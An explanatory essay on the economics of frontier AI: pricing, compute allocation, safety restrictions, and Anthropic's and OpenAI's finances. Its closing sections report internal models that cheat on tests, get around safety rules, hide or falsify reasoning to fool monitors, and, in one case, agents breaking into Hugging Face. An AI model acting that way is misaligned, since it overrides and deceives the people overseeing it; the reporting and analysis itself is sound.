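# How commercial incentives shape the use and restriction of frontier AI

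## How frontier AI earns money and how it is limited

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is software trained on very large amounts of text, images and other data, and it can write code, analyse documents, answer questions or carry out long tasks with tools. Developers, the companies that train these models, sell this work to the public, businesses and governments. They also limit it, because the skill that helps a bank find a flaw in its own software would also help a thief find it.

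As of December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their strongest models open to any paying customer or member of the public are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 family. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first among 74 models on 10 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). OpenAI launched Astra a week later.

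### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the stages of making a model. Workers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, an algorithm then runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) to the patterns in the data. In post-training, developers refine the model for use, largely by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They alternate this with tests until the model does what they want.

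Developers test frontier models for dangers. In 2025, several added safeguards before release because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. After testing, engineers combine the model with the other parts of a product, such as a chat window, web access and filters. For example, ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-5 was one of the models inside it.

The developer can then use the model internally and release it to others. Internal use means using the model for the developer's own work, such as writing the company's code. After release, the developer monitors and updates the model for as long as it stays on sale. These stages overlap in practice, so a developer may already be using a model to write code while still testing it.

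Customers don't pay for a new model before its release, so AI companies fund its development with sales of older models and, above all, money from investors, who pay now for a share of later profits. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was still far from profitable. Even so, investors were discussing a new round that would value the company at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

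Some developers must consider more than their investors' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its initial public offering, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. It is harder than the wording suggests to determine how much weight this duty carries when those interests conflict.

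Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, both spend and earn money on frontier AI. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors all at once. These companies also resell models to their own clients.

After release the customers start to pay:

- Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for an app, up to some limit on use.
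- Businesses and programmers mostly pay by the amount of text processed, through an API (a connection by which their own software sends requests to the model). Enterprises brought in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and by April 2026 more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million a year.
- Governments buy access for their own staff and agencies, and sometimes help to decide who else gets it.
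- Advertisers pay for space beside the answers in some free services.

### Tokens, prices and two kinds of cost

AI developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. A hundred tokens hold about 75 English words. Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output costs more, mainly because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the previous version's prices as $10 and $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, lists the same two figures for GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and on Amazon's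 and Microsoft's clouds.

At these prices, for example, a question of 2,000 tokens costs 1.6 cents and an answer of 500 tokens costs 2 cents. Developers care so much about agents because a single exchange like this brings in very little. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, with little step-by-step human direction, and at each step it rereads the record of its earlier steps. If an agent takes 100 steps and reads 50,000 tokens at each, it reads five million tokens, which cost $40 at Astra's full input price. Developers give a large discount on text the system has already stored (a "cache read"), and at Astra's rate of 40 cents per million tokens the same reading would cost about $2. Either way, the developer earns far more from the agent's task than from the single question, because the task uses more tokens.

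Subscribers, by contrast, pay a fixed fee however much they use, so the developer caps their use. *Two Meters*, by the programmer paddo (2026), reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the company advertised costs up to 45% lower for customers who paid by the token, while subscribers to its Max plan complained that they were using up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new models to subscribers by saying that they write fewer tokens for the same job, so the same allowance covers more work.

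The costs of training and inference underlie these prices. Developers pay for training before the first sale, and the amount does not depend on how many customers the model attracts. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference, which means running the trained model, adds a cost with every request. This cost has become more important because newer models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing.

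If a developer spends $1 billion to train a model, charges $40 per million output tokens and pays $10 per million for the chips and electricity to produce them, it has $30 per million left towards the cost of training. It would have to sell about 33 trillion tokens to recover that cost.

Once training ends, that billion is a sunk cost, meaning it stays spent whatever the developer does next. Decisions about the finished model should therefore depend on what it can still earn and what harm it may still do.

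*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes three main uses of a developer's compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run models: serving customers, capability research that produces stronger models, and safety research that makes models less likely to cause harm. Gan's economic model assumes a starting split of 45, 50 and 5 percent, which is not based on measurements of any company. In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that its parts are interchangeable, and adds that demand has historically exceeded supply. The parts are probably less interchangeable than the phrase implies, since Anthropic also warns that a change in its needs could leave it with leased equipment that suits them poorly.

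The three uses draw on the same scarce supply, so each has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. A couple who keep a spare room for guests give up the rent a lodger would have paid. When a developer uses chips for safety research for a week, it gives up whatever those chips would have earned from customers, or added to the next model, in that time.

### The kinds of restriction

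A product's price doesn't account for external harm, which is harm to people other than the product's maker and buyers. When a bar plays loud music until three in the morning, its owner and customers benefit, but its neighbours lose sleep. Similarly, if a criminal uses an AI model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital is harmed even if it has never bought anything from the model's maker.

A safety restriction is any limit on a model adopted to reduce harm to customers or outsiders. It can limit what the model may do, for whom, how fast or when. Developers usually combine several of these restrictions.

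- Delay: the developer postpones a launch until outside testers have finished trying to get around the safeguards.
- Training to refuse: post-training teaches the model to decline when a user asks how to make a nerve agent.
- Classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block or redirect those judged dangerous: a classifier spots a request for working attack code and stops the answer before the user sees it.
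- Limits on an agent's permissions: a coding agent may edit files in one folder, but a person has to approve before it deletes anything or connects to the internet.
- Usage rules: the contract forbids customers to use the model for fraud, and the developer closes the accounts of those who do.
- Identity checks: a security company proves who it is and what it does before it may ask for help in breaking into systems it has permission to test.
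- Rate limits: a cap on requests per hour slows down someone who is trying thousands of wordings of a forbidden question.
- Tiered access, which gives different users different capabilities or safeguards according to who they are: anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, while only approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research get Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without the full set of safeguards.
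- No release: the developer never offers the model to anyone outside.

The type of limit does not show whether its purpose is safety. The five-hour allowance that annoyed Anthropic's subscribers is a rate limit, but its evident purpose is to ration chips among people who pay a flat fee. A company may delay a launch because the model is dangerous, because it is not good enough yet, or because no chips are free to run it. Outsiders often have to rely on the company's own account of the reason.

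Safety restrictions also sometimes block legitimate requests. These wrongful refusals are common in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower price and with stricter cyber safeguards, and conceded that these might interfere with some vulnerability research and security testing. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version, Anthropic said that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some risky topics. These safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both harmless and dangerous requests, so wrongful refusals of this kind affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but the exact share is unknown.

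Most of the list applies only when the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model where nobody monitors them. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can also remove safeguards more easily, and that the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published.

### Unused, unreleased and restricted

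People often say that a company is "holding back" a model, and the phrase can describe three quite different situations.

An unused model's weights stay in storage, perhaps because the developer abandoned the model after testing or replaced it with a better one. The model earns nothing, and it can harm no one unless somebody steals it or starts running it again. The chips that trained it are very likely being used for other work.

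Companies can also make heavy use of models they haven't released. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model that was not for sale solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, at the level of a human gold medallist. Unreleased models can write a company's software, run its experiments and help to train their successors. They bring in no sales directly, though they may be worth a great deal. They can also do damage if they have access to networks and make mistakes or pursue the wrong goal, and restrictions aimed at customers, such as identity checks and usage rules, do little to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues remark that outsiders know especially little about such models, which makes it hard for them to tell whether a company is using an unreleased model heavily or not at all.

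Claude Fable 5.2 is an example of the remaining case, a model released with restrictions. It is sold to everyone and earns money, but its capabilities are limited on certain subjects. Mythos 5.2 shows that the same weights can be sold under two sets of limits at the same time.

When a model wrongly refuses a request, its developer turns away paid work, and a customer who meets too many of these refusals may switch to a competitor. But Anthropic says it can sell Fable to all users because the model has strong safeguards, and in June it tuned them to err on the side of blocking so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". By that account, the safeguards lost the company some sales but made the rest possible. When does the pursuit of profit lead developers to loosen the limits on frontier AI, and when does it lead them to tighten those limits?

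## Why an expensive model is rarely left unused

Developers disagree about how tightly to limit their models, but they seldom leave a finished frontier model in storage. The usual explanation has four premises:

1. Running a finished model for customers costs less than they will pay.
2. The model loses value quickly as better models arrive.
3. Rivals sell close substitutes, so customers who can't buy this model will buy another.
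4. The developer owes large fixed payments and has to satisfy investors.

If all four are true, a developer that stores a finished model gives up money that it needs and can't earn later.

Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). OpenAI will probably not go public until next year (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), and outsiders know less about its costs.

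### Money already spent

Training costs are not one of the premises, because they are sunk by the time a model is finished. People still often argue that a company must release an expensive model to recover them.

In a hypothetical case, two companies own identical models. The first spent $1 billion on training, and the second used a cheaper method that cost $10 million. Each expects to earn $300 million from its model after running costs and to pay $100 million in damages for harm the model causes. Both should release their models, even though the first company will never recover its $1 billion. If the expected damages rise to $400 million, both should hold their models back, and the first company's higher training cost gives it no extra reason to release.

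Training costs matter before training starts, when the company can still decide not to spend the money. They also matter indirectly afterwards, because investors look at whether the last model paid for itself before they fund the next one. A company that leaves a $1 billion model unused may struggle to raise $3 billion for its successor. This is a good reason to release the model, but it is based on the need for future funding rather than on the money already spent.

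### Does running a model pay?

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The remaining 85 cents is the margin that Palazzolo cites in response to doubts about the business in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

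This margin is recent. Kahn reports that serving costs rose 135% in a year, which puts them at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in those six months was $1.16 billion, so serving customers took about 88 cents of each dollar and the first premise was only just true.

Anthropic's finances look weaker when training and research are included. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) compares the company's revenue with all its spending on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic earned about 40 cents per dollar of that spending in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. It was reasonable to keep selling its models even when revenue covered less than half of this spending, because a finished model is worth running if it brings in enough to cover the cost of running it.

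An average can still mislead, because a developer deciding whether to run one more model cares about the cost of the extra requests. Those requests cost almost nothing if the developer has spare chips that it must pay for anyway, but if all its chips are busy, it has to rent more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on such compute in the third quarter, and that the company said it cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that compute of all kinds took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before, so revenue still comfortably exceeded the whole compute bill.

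### How quickly a model loses its value

Anthropic's October prospectus reports that over 80% of third-quarter revenue came from model versions less than six months old. This shows that a model earns most of its money while it is new, though an older model would not necessarily have become worthless. Many of the newer versions replaced Anthropic's own older ones, and customers would move when the same company offered something better at a similar price. The older versions would have kept some of those sales if Anthropic had released nothing new.

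A stored model loses value as rivals release their own. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) at six to 12 months. At that rate, a model that starts eight points ahead of its rivals would be four points ahead after six to 12 months and two points ahead after 12 to 24 months. A developer that stored the model for six months could lose half of its lead before selling anything.

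PitchBook adds that the cost of switching suppliers does not fade in this way. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has become part of the systems companies use to test and release their software, and replacing it takes more work than choosing another model from a menu. An older model can therefore keep earning money after it has lost its lead. This supports the second premise for a model nobody has started to use, but weakens it for one customers have already built into their work.

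### How close are the substitutes?

Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customer contracts let customers reduce or stop their use with little or no notice.

As rivals caught up in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's growth slowed and its prices came under pressure. Its revenue grew by 47% over the previous quarter, after growth of 144% in the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to the models, saying that users disliked several of Anthropic's releases and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Nolan also reports that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters.

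Revenue still grew by almost half in three months. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This suggests that buyers don't treat frontier models as interchangeable. Rivals' models seem to be close enough substitutes to slow a developer's growth and push down its prices, but so far not close enough to take most of its customers when it has a bad quarter.

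The same switching costs make it risky to keep a model off the market. If a bank spends six months building its software around a rival's model because the better one had not been released, it may not switch when the better one goes on sale.

### Payments that fall due anyway

Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for cloud capacity, under contracts that run as late as 2036. It owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

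Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely, mostly because they include different items and were calculated for different dates. The October prospectus listed about $265.6 billion of compute commitments at June 30. That figure appears to exclude leases signed but not yet started, which came to about $321.4 billion on the same date, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The two figures add up to $587 billion. Anthropic then signed more deals over the summer and autumn, and by late October Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The company's amended filing of November 2 listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases of every kind, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

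Cape Fear Advisors point out that $213.8 billion of the largest figure depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, or belongs to contracts that allow termination. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the total.

Like training costs, these bills don't in themselves make release more profitable, because Anthropic owes Google the minimum whether or not it releases its next model. They matter for two other reasons. First, capacity that Anthropic must pay for anyway is cheap to use, which strengthens the first premise. Second, Anthropic has not yet earned most of the money for the later years. Its prospectus warns that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, as Kahn reports. If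 growth falls short, the company will have to borrow or sell more shares, or it will fail to pay.

Anthropic could delay a model by a month, or probably a quarter, and still pay its suppliers. Sean reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, which is about what Anthropic would take in if every quarter matched the third. At the end of that quarter it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. It then raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The fourth premise is therefore a poor explanation of why Anthropic would hurry any particular release, but a much better one of why it can't make a habit of holding models back.

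Investors also add some pressure. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement under which Google will provide up to $20 billion of further financing, partly on condition that Anthropic's revenue over the preceding 12 months reaches certain targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past, but if a long delay in releasing a model made it miss one, Google could defer the money. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November, though its legal form lets it weigh a public purpose against their returns. OpenAI probably has less room to delay. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, still loses money, and needs to show sales growth to potential shareholders because it wants to list its shares next year.

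The pressure extends to the companies that build the data centers. By September 30, customers of Amazon's cloud business had promised it about $578 billion in future spending, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals 19% of that. SpaceX, which rents chips to AI companies, earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a single customer, and Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. These suppliers rely on such promises when they borrow and build. If developers stopped selling their best models, the suppliers would soon have reason to doubt they would be paid.

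### What a week's delay costs

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in a June 2026 essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after its release. After that, competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week a release is delayed shortens the most profitable period. Ball also argues that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve a model only to the hundred companies that a government allows to use it.

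The first point holds no matter how much the developer spent on training, although the word "recoup" makes it sound like the sunk cost fallacy. When a model is finished, its most profitable months are still ahead, and the developer loses some of them by waiting.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of the size of the loss. Before the final accounts came out, Mowshowitz put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If 80% of that came from recent model versions, that is $13.4 billion for the quarter, or a little over $1 billion a week. Without those versions, Anthropic would have lost only part of this, because some customers would have stayed on older ones. The table shows the cost of a week's delay for three hypothetical shares of lost revenue. The last column subtracts 15 cents per dollar for the cost of serving customers.

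| Share of the revenue lost without the newer models | Revenue lost per week | Lost per week after serving costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $103 million | $88 million |
| 25% | $258 million | $220 million |
| 50% | $517 million | $439 million |

The final revenue figure, $16.96 billion, would raise these amounts by about 1%.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which row is closest to the truth, and Anthropic may not know either. The 80% figure shows where customers spent their money, but the cost of delay depends on where they would have spent it without the newer models. A company that uses Claude to sort invoices might not notice the difference between two versions, while a software firm whose agents keep failing on the older one might leave within a week. Some of the revenue also came from new customers, who might have signed up even if Anthropic had sold only the older models.

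Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. If better models would have kept the increase at $6.8 billion, the weak ones cost Anthropic $1.4 billion, about a tenth of $13.4 billion. That supports the first row. But Anthropic still had new models that quarter, even if they were disappointing, and having none would presumably have cost more. Seasonal dips in demand could also explain part of the slowdown.

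The table assumes that a developer never recovers the money it loses during a week's delay. This is roughly right if rivals release their next models on the same date regardless. If a delay affects every developer equally, all their releases move back and each developer mostly earns the same money later.

### When a model may be worth leaving alone

Business users may get less out of AI than they spend on it, and if so, demand will eventually fall. Anthropic told investors to expect its growth rate to decline. It also pointed to the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year, but Lorica cautions that this is very different from the revenue available to companies that sell models. Weak demand would make a new model worth less. In the short run, though, it would also leave the developer paying for idle chips, and running a model on those chips costs very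 little. The developer would therefore be more likely to cut its prices than to put models into storage. Weak demand would mainly affect its decision about whether to train the next model.

A better objection is that compute is scarce. Forlini quotes Anthropic describing the compute market as "intensely competitive", and the company's purchases of expensive short-term capacity suggest that it was short of chips in the third quarter. When all the chips are busy, a new model can only run by displacing an old one. Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour running the old model and $13 running the new one. Leaving the new model unused then costs $3 an hour, because the chip still earns $10 with the old one.

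If the new model needs so many chips that it earns only $8 an hour, the developer should leave it unused. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5, a very large model, from its API because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks. A model may thus go out of use because it is expensive to run, however much its developer spent on training it.

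The most important objection for safety is that waiting has option value, meaning that it lets the developer decide later whether to release the model. A developer that holds a model back today can still release it next month, but it can't undo deaths caused by someone using a model it has already released. Waiting is more valuable when the possible harm is irreversible and when the developer will learn something in the meantime. If further testing would reveal nothing, the delay only costs money.

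Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $20 billion of irreversible harm. Four more weeks of testing would have an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Each week of delay costs the developer $220 million, as in the middle row of the table. Waiting then costs $880 million and prevents $1.6 billion of expected harm (10% × 80% × $20 billion), so waiting is worthwhile if the developer counts all of the harm. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, waiting saves it an expected $160 million and still costs it $880 million, so a developer that cares only about profit will release the model without the extra testing.

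In this example, society loses somewhat less from waiting than the developer does, because some of the sales the developer misses go to rivals and the buyers still get a usable product. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for society than for the developer. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so it keeps some of the option to hold the model back after release, though withdrawal can't undo harm that has already happened.

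The gap between the two calculations grows with the size of the disaster. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, and concedes that its own safeguards are incomplete. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, which would not cover harm on that scale. Option value is therefore a strong reason for society to want some models held back, but it gives developers a much weaker commercial reason to hold them back.

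Even a developer that decides to wait can let its own engineers use the model while testers look for the flaw.

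## Selling a model or keeping it for the company's own work

Companies usually still use their unreleased models internally. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

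Most internal work is more routine. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Volume is a poor measure of progress, because engineers who can get code with little effort will ask for more of it, including code they don't much need. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that handing a growing share of AI development to AI is speeding up the company's work.

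A developer can sell a model and use it for its own work at the same time, because another copy of the weights costs almost nothing. But the chips needed to run the model are scarce, so the developer has to decide how many to use for serving customers, and whether to offer those customers its best model or an older one.

### How a developer would divide its chips

Sales bring in money immediately. Research may bring a better model and a longer lead over rivals, but the money comes later and may not come at all. To compare the two, the developer has to estimate the extra profit from research, then discount it for the delay and the risk of failure.

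Suppose a developer has ten blocks of chips. The table gives invented values for each extra block, in millions of dollars of profit per week. The values fall because the developer serves the best-paying customers and runs the most promising experiments first.

| Block | Value if it serves customers | Value if it does research |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 14 |
| 2nd | 9 | 12 |
| 3rd | 8 | 10 |
| 4th | 7 | 8 |
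| 5th | 6 | 6 |
| 6th | 5 | 4 |
| 7th | 4 | 2 |

The developer should give five blocks to each use. Moving one more block to research would lose $6 million of profit from customers and gain only $4 million. In general, a profit-seeking developer moves compute between uses until the last unit earns the same in each. The developer should therefore keep selling even though research is worth more in total here ($50 million against $40 million).

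Now suppose better AI assistants double the value of all the research. A sixth research block is then worth $8 million, so the developer takes it from customers, who were paying $6 million for it. The developer stops there because a seventh block would add $4 million in research value but lose $7 million in customer payments.

A shortage of chips doesn't by itself favour either selling a model or keeping it for the company's own work. With eight blocks instead of ten, this developer would take one block from each use. Suppliers can cause shortages. Forlini reports Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need computing power for their own AI products and could put those needs first.

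A developer may sell its previous model and keep the newest for its own use because the newest could be dangerous or because rivals could copy it. If the newest model might cause a disaster, the developer has to weigh the revenue from selling it against the expected lawsuits and lost trust. Selling it also lets rivals train their own models on its answers, which may shorten the developer's lead. A chip shortage alone would rarely persuade a developer to hold back its newest model, because some customers would nearly always pay a great deal for the best model available.

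### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" in its prospectus, and its spending fits that description. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to research, model development, internal use and people who use Claude for free. Nobody outside the company can tell how much went to research alone.

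Other estimates that Gan collects vary a lot. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

Even Anthropic may not know very precisely how its compute is split. It plans its single pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and Forlini describes software, developed over years, that sends each job to suitable chips from several makers. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute, but it based this on best-effort labels from one week of 2026.

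The accounts also hint at how much Anthropic values research. On average, its customers pay far more than it spends on serving them, and it could presumably have sold more compute, since demand exceeded capacity. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of compute used for research above the revenue that unit would earn from customers, partly because research keeps the company ahead of its rivals. This is plausible, but the customers Anthropic turned away might have paid much less than the ones it served.

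Anthropic expects AI to make its research more productive still. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced on November 10 that it had met this threshold. It based that judgment on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

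A prospectus is an awkward source for claims like these, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a warning that a product may soon improve itself is also good advertising. But Anthropic appears to be spending as if it believes the claim.

### Who should give up chips for safety research?

Safety research also needs chips, which have to be diverted from serving customers or from capability research. Gan's paper examines which source a regulator should choose.

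The answer comes from a scenario, and its figures are not forecasts. Gan set many of its numbers to match a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, development starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At the start, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

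In the model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute. Halving its share therefore slows it by about 29%, and the final stage arrives 4.1 months late. Safety researchers learn half of what they learn without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use, and the rest again follows a square root:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

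Doubling the safety share to 10% thus speeds up learning by about a fifth.

If customers give up some service to make room for more safety work, capability research keeps its 50% share and every new model arrives on time. In the main case, the regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. This raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If the developer does more of the safety work early, the chance falls to about 51% with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger.

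Taking the chips from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, so the same amount of compute removes about 25% more of the danger. But customers then wait longer for the finished technology and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once it ends.

The better source of compute for the safety work therefore depends on how many of those chips customers can use afterwards. If they can use all of them, raising their share to 95%, the delay deprives them of a lot of compute, and the compute for safety work should come from their share. If they can't use more than their original 45%, it should come from capability research as well. The break-even point is 63.5%.

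The best source of extra safety compute also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, because trimming a large research budget causes little delay. Anthropic's share is 73%, so Gan concludes that on those figures the extra compute should come from slowing capability research.

This conclusion is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The 73% includes free users and internal use, and the true research share could be below 64%. The result also depends on how quickly customers' benefit from extra compute diminishes, which Gan had to assume. Under different assumptions, the break-even point ranges from 36.5% to 239.9%, and a break-even point above 100% means that capability research should be worthwhile no matter how much compute customers can use.

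A developer left to itself would probably take compute for safety from its customers rather than from capability research. If Anthropic does value its last unit of research compute more than its last sale, it loses less that way. Gan's regulator would take the compute from research because it also counts the danger. The pursuit of profit may therefore make developers even less willing to give up capability research for safety than to give up sales.

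### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that both companies were discussing whether to stop releasing their best models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control.

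The sources described two technical problems. The first is that developers using reinforcement learning reward a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety rules. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

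Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problems are fixable. The debate covers at least three options:

- Keep future frontier models for internal use only.
- Keep the models inside the company but let outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as enterprise work, science and mathematics.
- Stop training new models.

A developer that keeps its newest model for its own research gives up sales of that model but can still sell older ones. If research is worth as much as Anthropic's spending suggests, this may be a fairly small sacrifice for a while. The sacrifice grows as rivals release better models and customers leave.

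Narrow products would recover some of the lost revenue. A company could, for example, use its model to design a drug and sell the design without letting the buyer query the model. This would also make the model harder to copy. But the company would have to build and check a separate product for each field, while a general model can serve thousands of trades at once.

Stopping training would cost the developer most, because it would lose future models as well as present sales.

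An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even when that is costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

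All of this rests on anonymous sources, and "many employees" could mean a large minority or a few dozen people. Safety researchers may also be more willing than salespeople to talk to a reporter about danger. But neither company disputed in its reply that it has much stronger models or that it has struggled to control them, and Anthropic conceded the main objection to the internal-only option. Some employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety. A company can do this by keeping a dangerous model and using it heavily, as well as by releasing one too early, which is what people usually take the fear to mean.

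### Is an internal model safer?

Keeping a model internal prevents some kinds of harm. A stranger can't ask it for help with a nerve agent or bank fraud. The company knows who its users are, and it can switch the model off without breaking anyone else's software. If a model's main danger is that it would help criminals, internal use is a real safety measure, as long as nobody steals the weights.

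But keeping a model internal does much less to prevent accidents and loss of control. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety failures, including a July 2026 hack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

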